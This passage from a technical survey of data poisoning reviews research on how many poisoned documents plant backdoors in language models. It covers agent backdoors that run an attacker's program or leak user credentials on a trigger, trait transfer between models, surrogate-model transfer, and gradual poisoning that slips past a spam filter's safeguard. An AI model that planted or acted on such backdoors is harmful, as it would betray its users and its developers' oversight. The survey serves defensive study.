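where N is the size of the whole dataset. For a given success rate, the required m grows roughly as log log N. By this formula, a hundredfold larger dataset costs the attacker about five more poisoned examples. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data. The victim's training settings mattered far more than the size of the dataset: a sixteenfold cut in the learning rate, the size of each training step, raised the required number from 20 to 90.

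### How far the result reaches

Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours and did not put their models through realistic safety training, but a simulated version removed most of the backdoor's effect. They trained the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 corrective examples, in which German questions received English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

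Anthropic also notes that the result may not hold for larger models or for harder behaviours, such as planting flaws in code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which discusses agents that might steal data, warns that the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant such a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* directly tests whether poisoned pre-training text can produce a harder behaviour, in which a command-line agent downloads and runs the attacker's program. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

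With 0.1% of 100 billion tokens poisoned and a certain kind of file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for an agent built on a model with 4 billion parameters. In single runs with a rare string of characters as the trigger, success fell from 20% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish.

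This experiment did not vary the amount of clean text, so it cannot show whether the harder behaviour also needs a constant number of documents. It does show that any such constant would be much larger than 250. With the same poisoned text, the file-path attack succeeded more often on a larger model, succeeding on 51.9% of prompts at 1.7 billion parameters compared with 13.1% at 0.6 billion.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fine-tuning backdoor depends on the number of poisoned conversations or on their share of the data. The backdoor made an agent send out the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed the backdoor, even when these made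 up nearly half the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more commonly installed it. When they grouped the runs by share, they found no steady trend.

The clean data still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When clean conversations were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The random seed also mattered. Four runs with the same amounts of data and nearly identical training losses had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%, so a single run near the threshold is weak evidence of how much poison an attack needs. Because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, the study is better evidence that the poisoned share of the data does not determine success than that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant in very large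 datasets.

Other fine-tuning attacks needed far fewer examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor became reliable at about 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter one. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the input's length, reports an average success rate of 91% with 90 examples. The figure of 250 applies to one behaviour and one way of training, so a threat model should not use it as a general threshold.

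### When clean data helps the attacker

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to dilute a backdoor. In some cases it can strengthen one. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. A copy trained on those 5,000 plus 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

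In the poisoned lists, the name always appears together with the number task, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary conversation is

L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + qn))

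Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with m = 5,000, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched examples. If q is 0, clean data has no effect. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/m) however large n becomes, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the German experiment.

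The same thing happened in a small image classifier that learned to classify any digit with a white patch as a 7. Clarke and colleagues poisoned only the digits 0 to 4 and tested the patch on other digits. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised the attack's success from 9.8% to 60.5%, while adding as many images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%. These are all small models, and nobody has shown the effect in pre-training. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could miss a backdoor that appears only when the batch is combined with the rest of the data.

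Clean data can also weaken an attack. Clarke and colleagues cite two such results. In work by Rando and Tramèr, poisoning less than about 5% of preference data failed to create a universal backdoor. In an experiment on passing a trait from one model to another, drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased model nearly stopped the transfer.

No full theory explains these differences. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed how strong a trigger must be in a single-neuron model when the poisoned fraction is p. If the model cannot adapt its internal features to the data, the required strength grows as p^(−1/2), so cutting p a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can, the strength grows as p^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong. This helps explain why modern networks need so little poison.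 But the required strength still rises as p falls, so the theory does not predict that a fixed trigger needs a constant number of poisoned examples.

### Whether a larger dataset protects

The answer depends mainly on the attacker's goal:

| Goal | Clean examples that compete with the poison | If the clean data grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model bad in general | All of them | The attacker needs roughly ten times as much poison |
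| Degrade one group of inputs | Those from the same group | Protection grows only if the group does |
| Shift an opinion, without a trigger | Those on the same subject | Probably some protection |
| Plant a backdoor with a rare trigger | Almost none | Little protection, and occasionally a stronger backdoor |

The evidence on opinions is indirect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival, with the poison at a fixed share of the tokens. The largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet the bias before fine-tuning stayed roughly the same, especially at the higher poisoning rates. We would expect this if the poison's share of the tokens mattered, although model size also changed. After clean fine-tuning, the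 smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

A larger dataset can even make a backdoor attack easier. Souly and colleagues point out that it offers more places to insert poison, while the number of poisoned documents the attacker needs barely changes.

### Other ways to count the budget

Training examples can range from a single word to a whole book, so counting poisoned examples may understate the amount of poisoned data, as it did with the dictionary emails used against SpamBayes. For text, measuring the attacker's budget in tokens is often more informative. Anthropic similarly points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned web page enters the training set could make that page longer.

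Clean-label attacks poison examples of one class, so some researchers measure the attacker's budget as a share of that class. Turner and colleagues used 75 altered photographs, which were 0.15% of the training set but 1.5% of their class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) defines the rate this way for clean-label attacks. It sets the rate at 50% because two of the attacks it tests worked poorly at 10%. Half of one class is a much smaller share of the whole training set.

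An attacker may also have to post far more poisoned documents than end up in the training data. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled, and estimate that about 4% of the comments posted there would survive text extraction and filtering into a training corpus. An attempt on a page chosen at random therefore has about a 0.13% chance of success, so placing 250 poisoned documents would take about 190,000 attempts. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) instead gives a cost in money, citing a price of about $60 for control of 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images.

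For the weekly spam filter, accounts are the natural unit. An attacker needs 500 accounts to get 500 false reports counted if the provider counts one report per account, but only 50 if it counts ten, although m and p are the same in both cases.

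## What the attacker knows, and whether attacks transfer between models

A spammer with 500 accounts still has to decide what the 500 messages will say. The best choice depends on the filter, which the spammer may know little about.

### What there is to know

| Item | In the weekly spam filter | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The other 99,500 messages | An insider or intruder, though anyone can collect similar mail |
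| Features | Whether the filter uses only words or also the sender's reputation | An insider, though outsiders can guess some of them |
| Architecture and algorithm | Whether it counts words or trains a neural network, and the penalty weight λ | Anyone, if the provider uses open-source software |
| Trained parameters θ | The score of each word | Anyone, if the provider publishes the model |
| Test inputs | The exact text of the message that the filter should get wrong | The message's sender |
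| Defence | The limit on reports from one account | An insider, or someone who experiments with accounts |

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) write the first four items as a tuple κ = (D, X, f, θ), where X is the set of features and f is the learning algorithm together with its loss. Cinà and colleagues add the test inputs. Knowing the defence helps an attacker design poison that gets past it.

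If the victim trains a model from scratch, the attacker can't know its parameters θ when designing the poison, because they don't exist yet. At best the attacker knows the parameters of an earlier model and the procedure for training the new one. For neural networks, even the full procedure doesn't determine θ, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order.

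Knowing the test input can matter as much as knowing the model. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated the feature-collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* and succeeded 92% of the time in a setting close to the original. When they mirrored the target photograph after designing the poison, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time.

### One label for different attackers

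A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, its data and its training, a gray-box attacker knows some of it, and a black-box attacker knows almost nothing. Researchers define these terms differently, and their definitions of "black-box" vary the most.

The black-box attacker in Demontis and colleagues' work knows the features but not the training data or the type of classifier, and cannot query the model. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, the black-box attacker alters images from the victim's own training set, and only the victim's network is unfamiliar. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) call an attacker black-box only if the attacker knows none of the first four items, and white-box if the attacker knows all four "at least partially". By that definition, some attackers that other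 researchers call gray-box would be white-box.

Cinà and colleagues separate two kinds of black-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs poison on a stand-in model. Cinà and colleagues point out that this requires partial knowledge of the victim's data or model. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the victim's model and uses the outputs to improve the attack. Most black-box poisoning attacks are transfer attacks. The spammer who sends test emails to their own accounts is making queries, so a description of their attack should include query access as well as the term "black-box".

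### Rating each kind of knowledge separately

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, replace the single label with four ratings:

- **Features:** which features the attacker can read.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm and its settings.
- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

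Leverage is a capability, but it belongs in this section because an attacker may be able to read a feature without being able to change it. For example, a spammer can look up when someone else registered a web domain but can't change that date.

Suciu and colleagues tested the ratings with StingRay, a targeted clean-label attack. StingRay starts from training examples that resemble the target and already have the label the attacker wants, then copies some of the target's features into them. On an Android malware detector, the attacker wanted one malicious app to pass as harmless, and could add up to 425 harmless-looking apps, or 0.5% of the training set. On an image classifier, the attacker wanted one photograph to get a chosen wrong label. The table gives the share of attacks that worked on the victim's model:

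| Limit on the attacker | Malware detector | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% |
| About 40% of features hidden | 12% | 63% |
| 80% of features hidden (66% for images) | 3% | 71% |
| Different algorithm, settings or architecture | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Only 10% of training examples known (70% for images) | 27% | 68% |
| Only 40% of features changeable (25% for images) | 32% | 70% |

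Hiding features from the attacker nearly stopped the attack on the malware detector, while hiding the algorithm weakened it much less. Attackers without the features would not have noticed the failure, because 77–79% of their attacks seemed to work on their own stand-in models.

Hiding pixels from the attacker made little difference to the attack on the image classifier. Suciu and colleagues hid the pixels around the edge, which carry less information about what a photograph shows. The malware detector is a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each of 545,333 features, so a stand-in model that lacks many of them is a poor copy.

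According to Suciu and colleagues, security companies tend to keep their features secret, while research on black-box attacks mostly assumes the algorithm is hidden from the attacker. If the malware result carries over to spam filtering, a mail provider would gain more by using signals that senders cannot see, such as a private reputation score, than by hiding which algorithm it uses. The malware result comes from one linear classifier, so it is weak evidence for this conclusion.

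### Designing poison on a stand-in

An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge can train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the one they cannot see. Against the weekly filter, the method would work like this:

1. The spammer collects labelled mail that resembles the provider's, for example from a public collection and their own accounts. Call this D̂.
2. They choose a plausible learning algorithm and train a surrogate on D̂.
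3. They solve the two-level problem for the surrogate and keep the poison that does best.
4. They submit the poison through their accounts and wait for the provider to retrain.

This replaces κ with κ̂ = (D̂, X, f̂, θ̂), where the hats mark substitutes. The separately trained network that Turner and colleagues used to make their clean-label backdoor was a surrogate. Transferability is how well poison designed on one model works on another. The attacker can measure success on the surrogate before step 4, but the malware results show that this measurement can be misleading.

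### Why poison transfers

Suppose the attacker starts from an ordinary example and can move its features by a distance of at most ε. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss on clean data after retraining, taken with respect to those features. The loss rises fastest in the direction of g, so an attacker who knew g would move the example by ε in that direction and raise the loss by about ε‖g‖.

The attacker has only ĝ, the same gradient computed on the surrogate, and moves the example along that instead. Demontis and colleagues approximate the loss by a straight line near the starting point, which gives

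increase in the victim's loss ≈ ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ ≤ ε‖g‖

Dividing the surrogate attacker's damage by the white-box attacker's gives the gradient alignment:

R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, R is 1 and the attacker loses nothing by using a surrogate. At 60 degrees R is 0.5, so the attacker does half the damage. At 90 degrees the poison does nothing, and beyond that it improves the victim's model.

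In the formula, transfer depends on the target's vulnerability, ‖g‖, and on alignment. Alignment involves both models, while vulnerability is a property of the target alone. A model with a small λ can fit individual examples closely, so its gradients tend to be larger and poison affects it more.

Demontis and colleagues add a third influence on transfer, the complexity of the surrogate. A complex surrogate's loss can be very uneven and can change with its training data, so the attacker may find a peak that the victim's loss doesn't have.

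They tested this with availability attacks on several simple classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s, using 500 training images and poisoning up to 20% of the training set. The attacks did more damage to targets with weaker penalties than to targets of the same type with stronger ones. The best surrogates for poisoning usually had about the same penalty level as the target, while simple surrogates generally worked best for evasion. They conclude that alignment matters more for poisoning and an even loss matters more for evasion.

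A spammer would therefore benefit from learning the provider's approximate λ, but couldn't check R, because that requires g. Alignment also doesn't guarantee damage. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were quite robust to the transferred poison. Neural networks were too when the poison came from strongly penalised linear surrogates, possibly because the networks can fit a few odd examples without changing their other answers.

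### Tests on models the attacker has not seen

Surrogates are less reliable for deep networks because two networks with the same architecture and data end up with different parameters. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found that poison designed on a single surrogate worked on that network at that stage of training but failed on newly initialised ones. They used 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. For each one, they looked two training steps ahead and measured how close the poison had brought the network to the wrong answer, then adjusted the poison to improve the average across surrogates. Whenever a surrogate finished training, they restarted it with new random parameters.

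In one study, the attacker wanted a network to label one particular bird as a dog, using slightly altered dog photographs with correct labels. With 1% of 50,000 training images poisoned, attacks of this kind succeeded 40–90% of the time on networks trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. The poison also transferred between architectures, but better in some directions than others. Images designed on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on other architectures, while images designed on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20.

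Huang and colleagues then uploaded the poisoned dataset to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains an image classifier and hides the architecture and the training method. They trained 20 models there, two for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, and accuracy on other images barely changed. This is good evidence of transfer to an unknown architecture and unknown training settings. It is weaker evidence of transfer to unknown data, because the researchers had all the clean images when they designed the poison.

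Schwarzschild and colleagues found much weaker results for several other published attacks. They first reproduced four in roughly their original settings, where success rates ranged from 69% to 92%, then changed one condition at a time. Under ordinary training practice, such as randomly flipping and cropping images, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%. The rate for convex polytope, which surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, fell from 88% to 19%. One backdoor attack's rate fell from 69% to 18% when the victim used a more common architecture.

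They also built a benchmark with the same rules for every attack. The victim freezes a network trained on other photographs and trains only its last layer, on 2,500 images of which 25 are poisoned. The attacker has one network, and the victim uses either that one or one of two others:

| Attack | Success on the attacker's network | Success on unseen networks |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% |
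| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% |
| Turner's clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% |

Bullseye polytope, a later version of convex polytope, was by far the strongest attack when the attacker had the victim's network, but no better than the hidden-trigger backdoor when they didn't.

The two papers are compatible, because attacks that copy a target's features inside one network depend on that network's quirks, whereas MetaPoison searches for poison that works on many networks. Witches' Brew, another attack designed for retraining from scratch, succeeded 26% of the time when Schwarzschild and colleagues tested it on three architectures, only one of which the attacker had. None of the five attacks in the table reached 3% in that test. We can therefore infer little about transfer from a result on one known network, or about what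 a better attack could do from the results of a weak one.

### Transfer between language models

For text classifiers, recent evidence suggests that a surrogate works better when it belongs to the same broad family as the target. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) uses a surrogate only to choose which training texts carry the trigger. Choices made with BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT, three closely related transformer models, worked well on all three. Choices made with an LSTM, an older type of network, usually worked less well on the transformers, especially on film reviews.

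A difference in size between language models seems to be a smaller obstacle to transfer. *Winter Soldier* (2025) poisons pre-training data so that a model gives a secret answer to a secret prompt. It measures the result with a p-value, the probability of seeing such a good match by chance, so a smaller value means a stronger effect. On a model with 135 million parameters, poison designed on a model of the same size gave a p-value of about 8 in 10,000, while poison designed on a model with 1.4 billion parameters gave about 3 in 100 billion. The same-size model was the worst of the three surrogates tested, so Demontis and colleagues' advice to match the target's complexity may not extend to language models.

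Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text that never mentions the trait, seemed to require an attacker to know much more. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which developers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes becomes a cat lover too. In earlier work, the effect nearly vanished when the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was Qwen, a different company's model. An attacker would therefore have had to know which model the victim would fine-tune, and have access to it or a closely related model.

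Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, largely removed that requirement. They told a teacher model to love a chosen person, country or religion and to answer 52,000 ordinary requests concisely. They deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or that another language model judged favourable to it, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on answers from Google's Gemma-3, named the chosen subject as its favourite in 33–80% of its answers, depending on the subject, even after the researchers had removed a random tenth of the data. Models fine-tuned on clean data almost never did.

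The strength of the transfer was hard to predict. Data from Gemma-3 in favour of Ronald Reagan worked on 96% of test questions with Qwen3-14B, 74% with Llama-3.1-8B and only 6% with Gemma-4-12B, whose name suggests it is the student most closely related to the teacher. For Catholicism, the same three models scored 12%, 40% and 38%. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations during pre-training, such as between a style of wording and a country. This would explain why the transfer doesn't require teacher and student to start from the same parameters. They haven't identified which patterns in the text cause the effect.

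The attack needs little knowledge but a lot of access, since all the fine-tuning data in the main tests was poisoned. In smaller tests, success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An attacker who publishes a whole fine-tuning dataset could poison a large enough share of it, but one who adds a few examples to someone else's dataset could not.

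### Attacks that need almost no knowledge

Some of the most effective attacks don't use a surrogate. To plant Gu and colleagues' digit backdoor, an attacker only has to pick a pixel and a false label. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes requires knowing that the filter learns from words, and the spammer who marks 500 advertisements "not spam" needs to know only that the filter uses such reports. Cinà and colleagues note that an attacker can use a trigger without solving an optimisation problem, although the attack may then be less effective and easier to detect.

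The same 250 documents produced the gibberish backdoor at every model size Souly and colleagues tested, so an attacker using it wouldn't need to know the architecture, the parameters or how much clean data the developer had.

An attacker's knowledge can make up for a lack of control over the data. An attacker who can't choose labels has to make correctly labelled examples misleading, which usually requires studying a model. When the attacker controls both text and labels, as with web pages used for pre-training, defenders can't count on much protection from keeping the model secret.

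### Worst case or flattering condition?

Researchers who test defences often assume a white-box attacker as a worst case. A defence that works only while λ or the architecture stays secret could fail after a leak, or against an attacker with a good surrogate model. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose strong white-box attackers for this reason when they tested a defence that limits how far each example can move the model and adds noise during training. The defence helped against several attacks but did little against one strong indiscriminate attack. They call that attack unrealistic, but the result still counts as a failure for anyone who wants a worst-case guarantee.

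Suciu and colleagues object that most security-critical systems use proprietary models, so a white-box test can exaggerate the danger. The fall from 85% to 8.5% in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark supports this objection.

Whether the assumption overstates the attacker's knowledge also depends on how the victim builds the model. If the mail provider downloads a public language model, freezes most of it and trains the last layer on user reports, any spammer can download the same model and can realistically know nearly all the parameters. If the provider trains its own filter on private mail, the spammer has to rely on a surrogate model or on an attack that needs no model.

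A white-box test can also miss the worst case. Demontis and colleagues found that poison designed on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than poison designed on the target. The search for poison can get stuck at a low local maximum of the target's uneven loss, and a smoother surrogate can lead it to a higher one. A defender who wants to estimate the worst case should test poison from several surrogates as well as from the model itself.

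## When the attacker acts: once, repeatedly or in response to the learner

In the two-level problem, the attacker chooses the poison once, before the victim trains on it. Researchers call this the offline setting, and most of the attacks described so far belong to it. It fits a model trained once on a dataset published once, but it fits the weekly spam filter less well, because the spammer can see how last week's reports worked before filing the next ones. Bursztein described repeated attempts of this kind against Gmail's classifier.

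### Learning from a stream

In the online setting, examples arrive one after another and the model changes after each one. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied a learner that updates like this at step t:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t ∇[ℓ(f_θt(x_t), y_t) + λρ(θ_t)]

The learner takes a gradient descent step on the loss for the newest example, with learning rate η_t. The attacker may change up to K of the T examples in the stream.

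Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two attackers by which models count towards the attacker's objective A. A semi-online attacker maximises A(θ_T), which depends only on the final model. A fully online attacker maximises A(θ_1) + … + A(θ_T), the sum over every model during learning. For example, a spammer planning one big campaign for a certain Friday is semi-online, while one who sends spam every day is fully online.

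The names are misleading because neither attacker reacts to anything. Both know the whole data stream and its order in advance, as well as the algorithm, its settings and any defence. This is a worst case, since a real spammer, for example, would not know next month's mail.

In the online setting, the order of examples matters. Wang and Chaudhuri tested linear classifiers on streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including one of spam. Their attacks did more damage than flipping labels or an offline attack that put its poison at random positions. The best positions depended on the learner. Semi-online attacks changed examples near the end of the stream when the learning rate stayed constant or shrank slowly, and near the start when it shrank quickly, because later examples then barely moved the model. Fully online attacks mostly struck early, though on some datasets they spread their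 changes out.

The semi-online setting was easier to attack. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that the final model depends heavily on a few examples. They suggest using an average of recent models instead but did not test this. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) classifies a defence as weak if a simple attack can steer the learner to a chosen model by changing a few examples, and as strong if no number of changed examples is enough.

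### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the future. At each step a new example z_t arrives. The attacker sees it and the current model θ_t, and replaces z_t with a_t. The learner then updates:

θ_{t+1} = U(θ_t, a_t)

Here U is the learner's update rule, such as the gradient step above. The attacker knows U and all the data so far, but not later examples or the distribution they come from. Each step costs the attacker

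cost_t = α H(θ_t) + C(z_t, a_t)

where H measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, C measures how much they changed the example, and α sets the balance between the two. The attacker tries to minimise the sum of γ^t cost_t over time. With γ at 0.99, later costs count slightly less than earlier ones. Engineers who run chemical plants face the same kind of problem and often solve it as follows:

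1. Estimate from the data so far what future data will look like.
2. Simulate the next steps and find the cheapest sequence of changes.
3. Make only the first of those changes.
4. Look at the new state and plan again.

In a small test, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers. The true centres were −1 and +1, the learner started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push its estimates out to −3 and +3. These were the attacker's total costs over 500 steps:

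| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of the current step only | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Knows the whole stream in advance | 1,256 |

Planning ahead cut the attacker's cost by almost two-thirds, while knowing the future cut it by less than 1%. The planner made large changes early, then small ones to hold the model in place. On ten streams made from real datasets, the short-sighted attacker did little better than doing nothing. On the seven streams where the planner had enough computing time to look 80 steps ahead, it matched the attacker that knew the future.

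Zhang and colleagues also proved that having to estimate the distribution adds at most γGε/(1 − γ)² to the attacker's total cost, where ε is the error in the estimate, on a scale from 0 to 2, and G is the highest possible cost of one step. This bound is weak because, with γ at 0.99, it exceeds the highest possible total cost, G/(1 − γ), unless ε is below about 0.01. The experiments are better evidence that the attacker does not need to know the future.

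However, the attacker in these experiments could alter every example in the stream and saw the model's parameters at every step. A spammer who supplies 0.5% of the mail and can only test which folder a message lands in has far less control.

### Gradual poisoning

Many systems that keep learning use the current model to screen new data. An attacker can exploit this by adding poison gradually, so that each batch passes the screening because earlier batches have already shifted the model.

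In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector that monitors traffic between 12 hubs of a large computer network. The detector learns the main patterns in a week's traffic and raises an alarm when a five-minute window departs too far from them. Its operator retrains it every week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out the windows it flagged. Before flooding a victim with traffic along one route, the attacker sends junk traffic along that route, mostly when it is already busy, so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

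Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, gives figures for sudden and gradual versions of the attack:

| Attack | Extra traffic on the route | Share of floods that the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.67% |
| Sudden, one week | 10% | 28% |
| Sudden, one week | About 18% | 50% |
| Gradual, three weeks | 5% more each week | 50% |
| Gradual, three weeks | 15% more each week | More than 70% |

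*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that the gradual attack needs significantly less junk traffic than the sudden one and takes only moderately longer. This is true of the traffic added in any single week, but a 5% rise in each of three weeks compounds to about 16%, not far below the 18% the sudden attack needs. The gradual attack's main advantage is stealth. At growth rates of 5% or less, the screening removed only about 5% of the junk traffic. At 15%, it removed much more at first, but within about a month the poisoned detector was accepting nearly all of it.

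The comparison is imperfect because the one-week results come from real traffic, while Nelson simulated the traffic for the gradual attacks. The real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poisoning.

A slow attack can also fail. Rubinstein and colleagues built a second detector using statistical methods less sensitive to outliers. When junk traffic grew by 2% a week, the original detector missed more than half of the floods after ten weeks, and the new one missed fewer than 20%. Against faster growth, the new detector's miss rate peaked after a few weeks, then fell, because it rejected more of the junk as the amount increased. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested a neural network that monitors industrial control systems and keeps retraining on new data. On one dataset, the network resisted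 poisoning for all ten relevant attacks.

### A slow drift in the spam filter

Suppose the weekly filter scores words as SpamBayes does, and half of its 100,000 training messages are spam. The word "pharmacy" appears in 1,000 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones, so its spam score is 1,000/1,020, or 0.98. As a safeguard, if the number of legitimate messages containing a word more than doubles in a week, the provider discards the new "not spam" reports on messages with that word.

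If the spammer files all 500 reports at once, the count jumps from 20 to 520 and the provider discards them. The spammer can instead build up over five weeks:

| Week | False reports | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 140 | 160 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 300 | 320 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 500 | 520 | 0.66 |

The count never more than doubles from one week to the next, and the final score is the same as if the sudden attack had got through. The safeguard fails because it compares each week with the one before, which already contains poison. Comparing with week 0 would expose the attack in week 2, when the count has quadrupled. But it would also discard honest reports if, say, a new pharmacy chain started emailing its customers, and the provider retrains to keep up with changes like that.

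The slow attack takes the spammer 1,020 false reports instead of 500. Because the filter trains only on the current week's mail, the score returns to 0.98 a week after the reports stop. A filter that also trained on older mail would recover more slowly, but the spammer would need more reports to change the score.

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers call an attacker adaptive for having any of three different abilities:

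| Ability | Against the weekly filter |
|---|---|
| Sees the clean data before choosing the poison | Reads the other 99,500 messages, then writes 500 |
| Reacts to the learner's current state | Sends test emails after each retraining and adjusts the next reports |
| Knows the defence | Finds out about the doubling rule and stays within it |

Here, "adaptive" refers to the first two abilities and "defence-aware" to the third. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use "adaptive" differently, for a targeted attack that beat the defence Nelson and colleagues built for SpamBayes.

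An attacker can have one of these abilities without the others. Wang and Chaudhuri's attackers know the clean data and the defence but never react. The spammer in the drift example knows the defence and follows a fixed schedule, without reading other people's mail or testing the filter. A report that a defence withstands "adaptive attacks" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which of these abilities the attackers had.

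### Whether seeing the clean data helps

An attacker who sees the clean data can tailor the poison to its chance features, such as a group of emails that happens to be small that week, while one who doesn't has to choose a strategy that works on average. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that a learner can remove most of the first attacker's advantage.

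The learner collects a much larger pool of examples than it needs, picks a small subset at random and trains only on that. An attacker who has seen the whole pool can't predict which examples the learner will pick, so seeing the pool helps little. If an algorithm works on n examples against an attacker who cannot see the data, the same algorithm run on the random subset works almost equally well against one who can. Blanc and Valiant prove this for attackers who add, delete or replace examples, or only change labels, provided both attackers can make the same kinds of changes and have the same budget. Blanc, Lange, Malik and Tan had earlier conjectured the result and proved it for attackers who only add data and for algorithms that use only averages over the data.

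The pool has to be large. The theorem guarantees the result with a pool of size

m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴)

where d is the number of different things the attacker could turn an example into, and ε is the largest difference we will tolerate in any test of the two outcomes. For deletion, d is 2, because the attacker either keeps an example or removes it. For a filter that trains on 100,000 messages, n⁴ alone is 10²⁰, so no mail provider could use the guarantee as it stands. A smaller pool may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

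Some increase in the number of examples needed is unavoidable. Suppose a learner draws items at random to estimate how many equally common kinds exist, and there are a million kinds. Against an attacker who deletes items blindly, roughly a thousand draws are enough, because repeats start to appear by then. An attacker who sees the draws can delete just the repeats, and the learner then needs on the order of a million draws. Blanc and Valiant also cite a 2025 result showing that, when examples can take infinitely many values, a certain learning task is possible against an attacker who adds examples blindly but impossible against one who sees the data.

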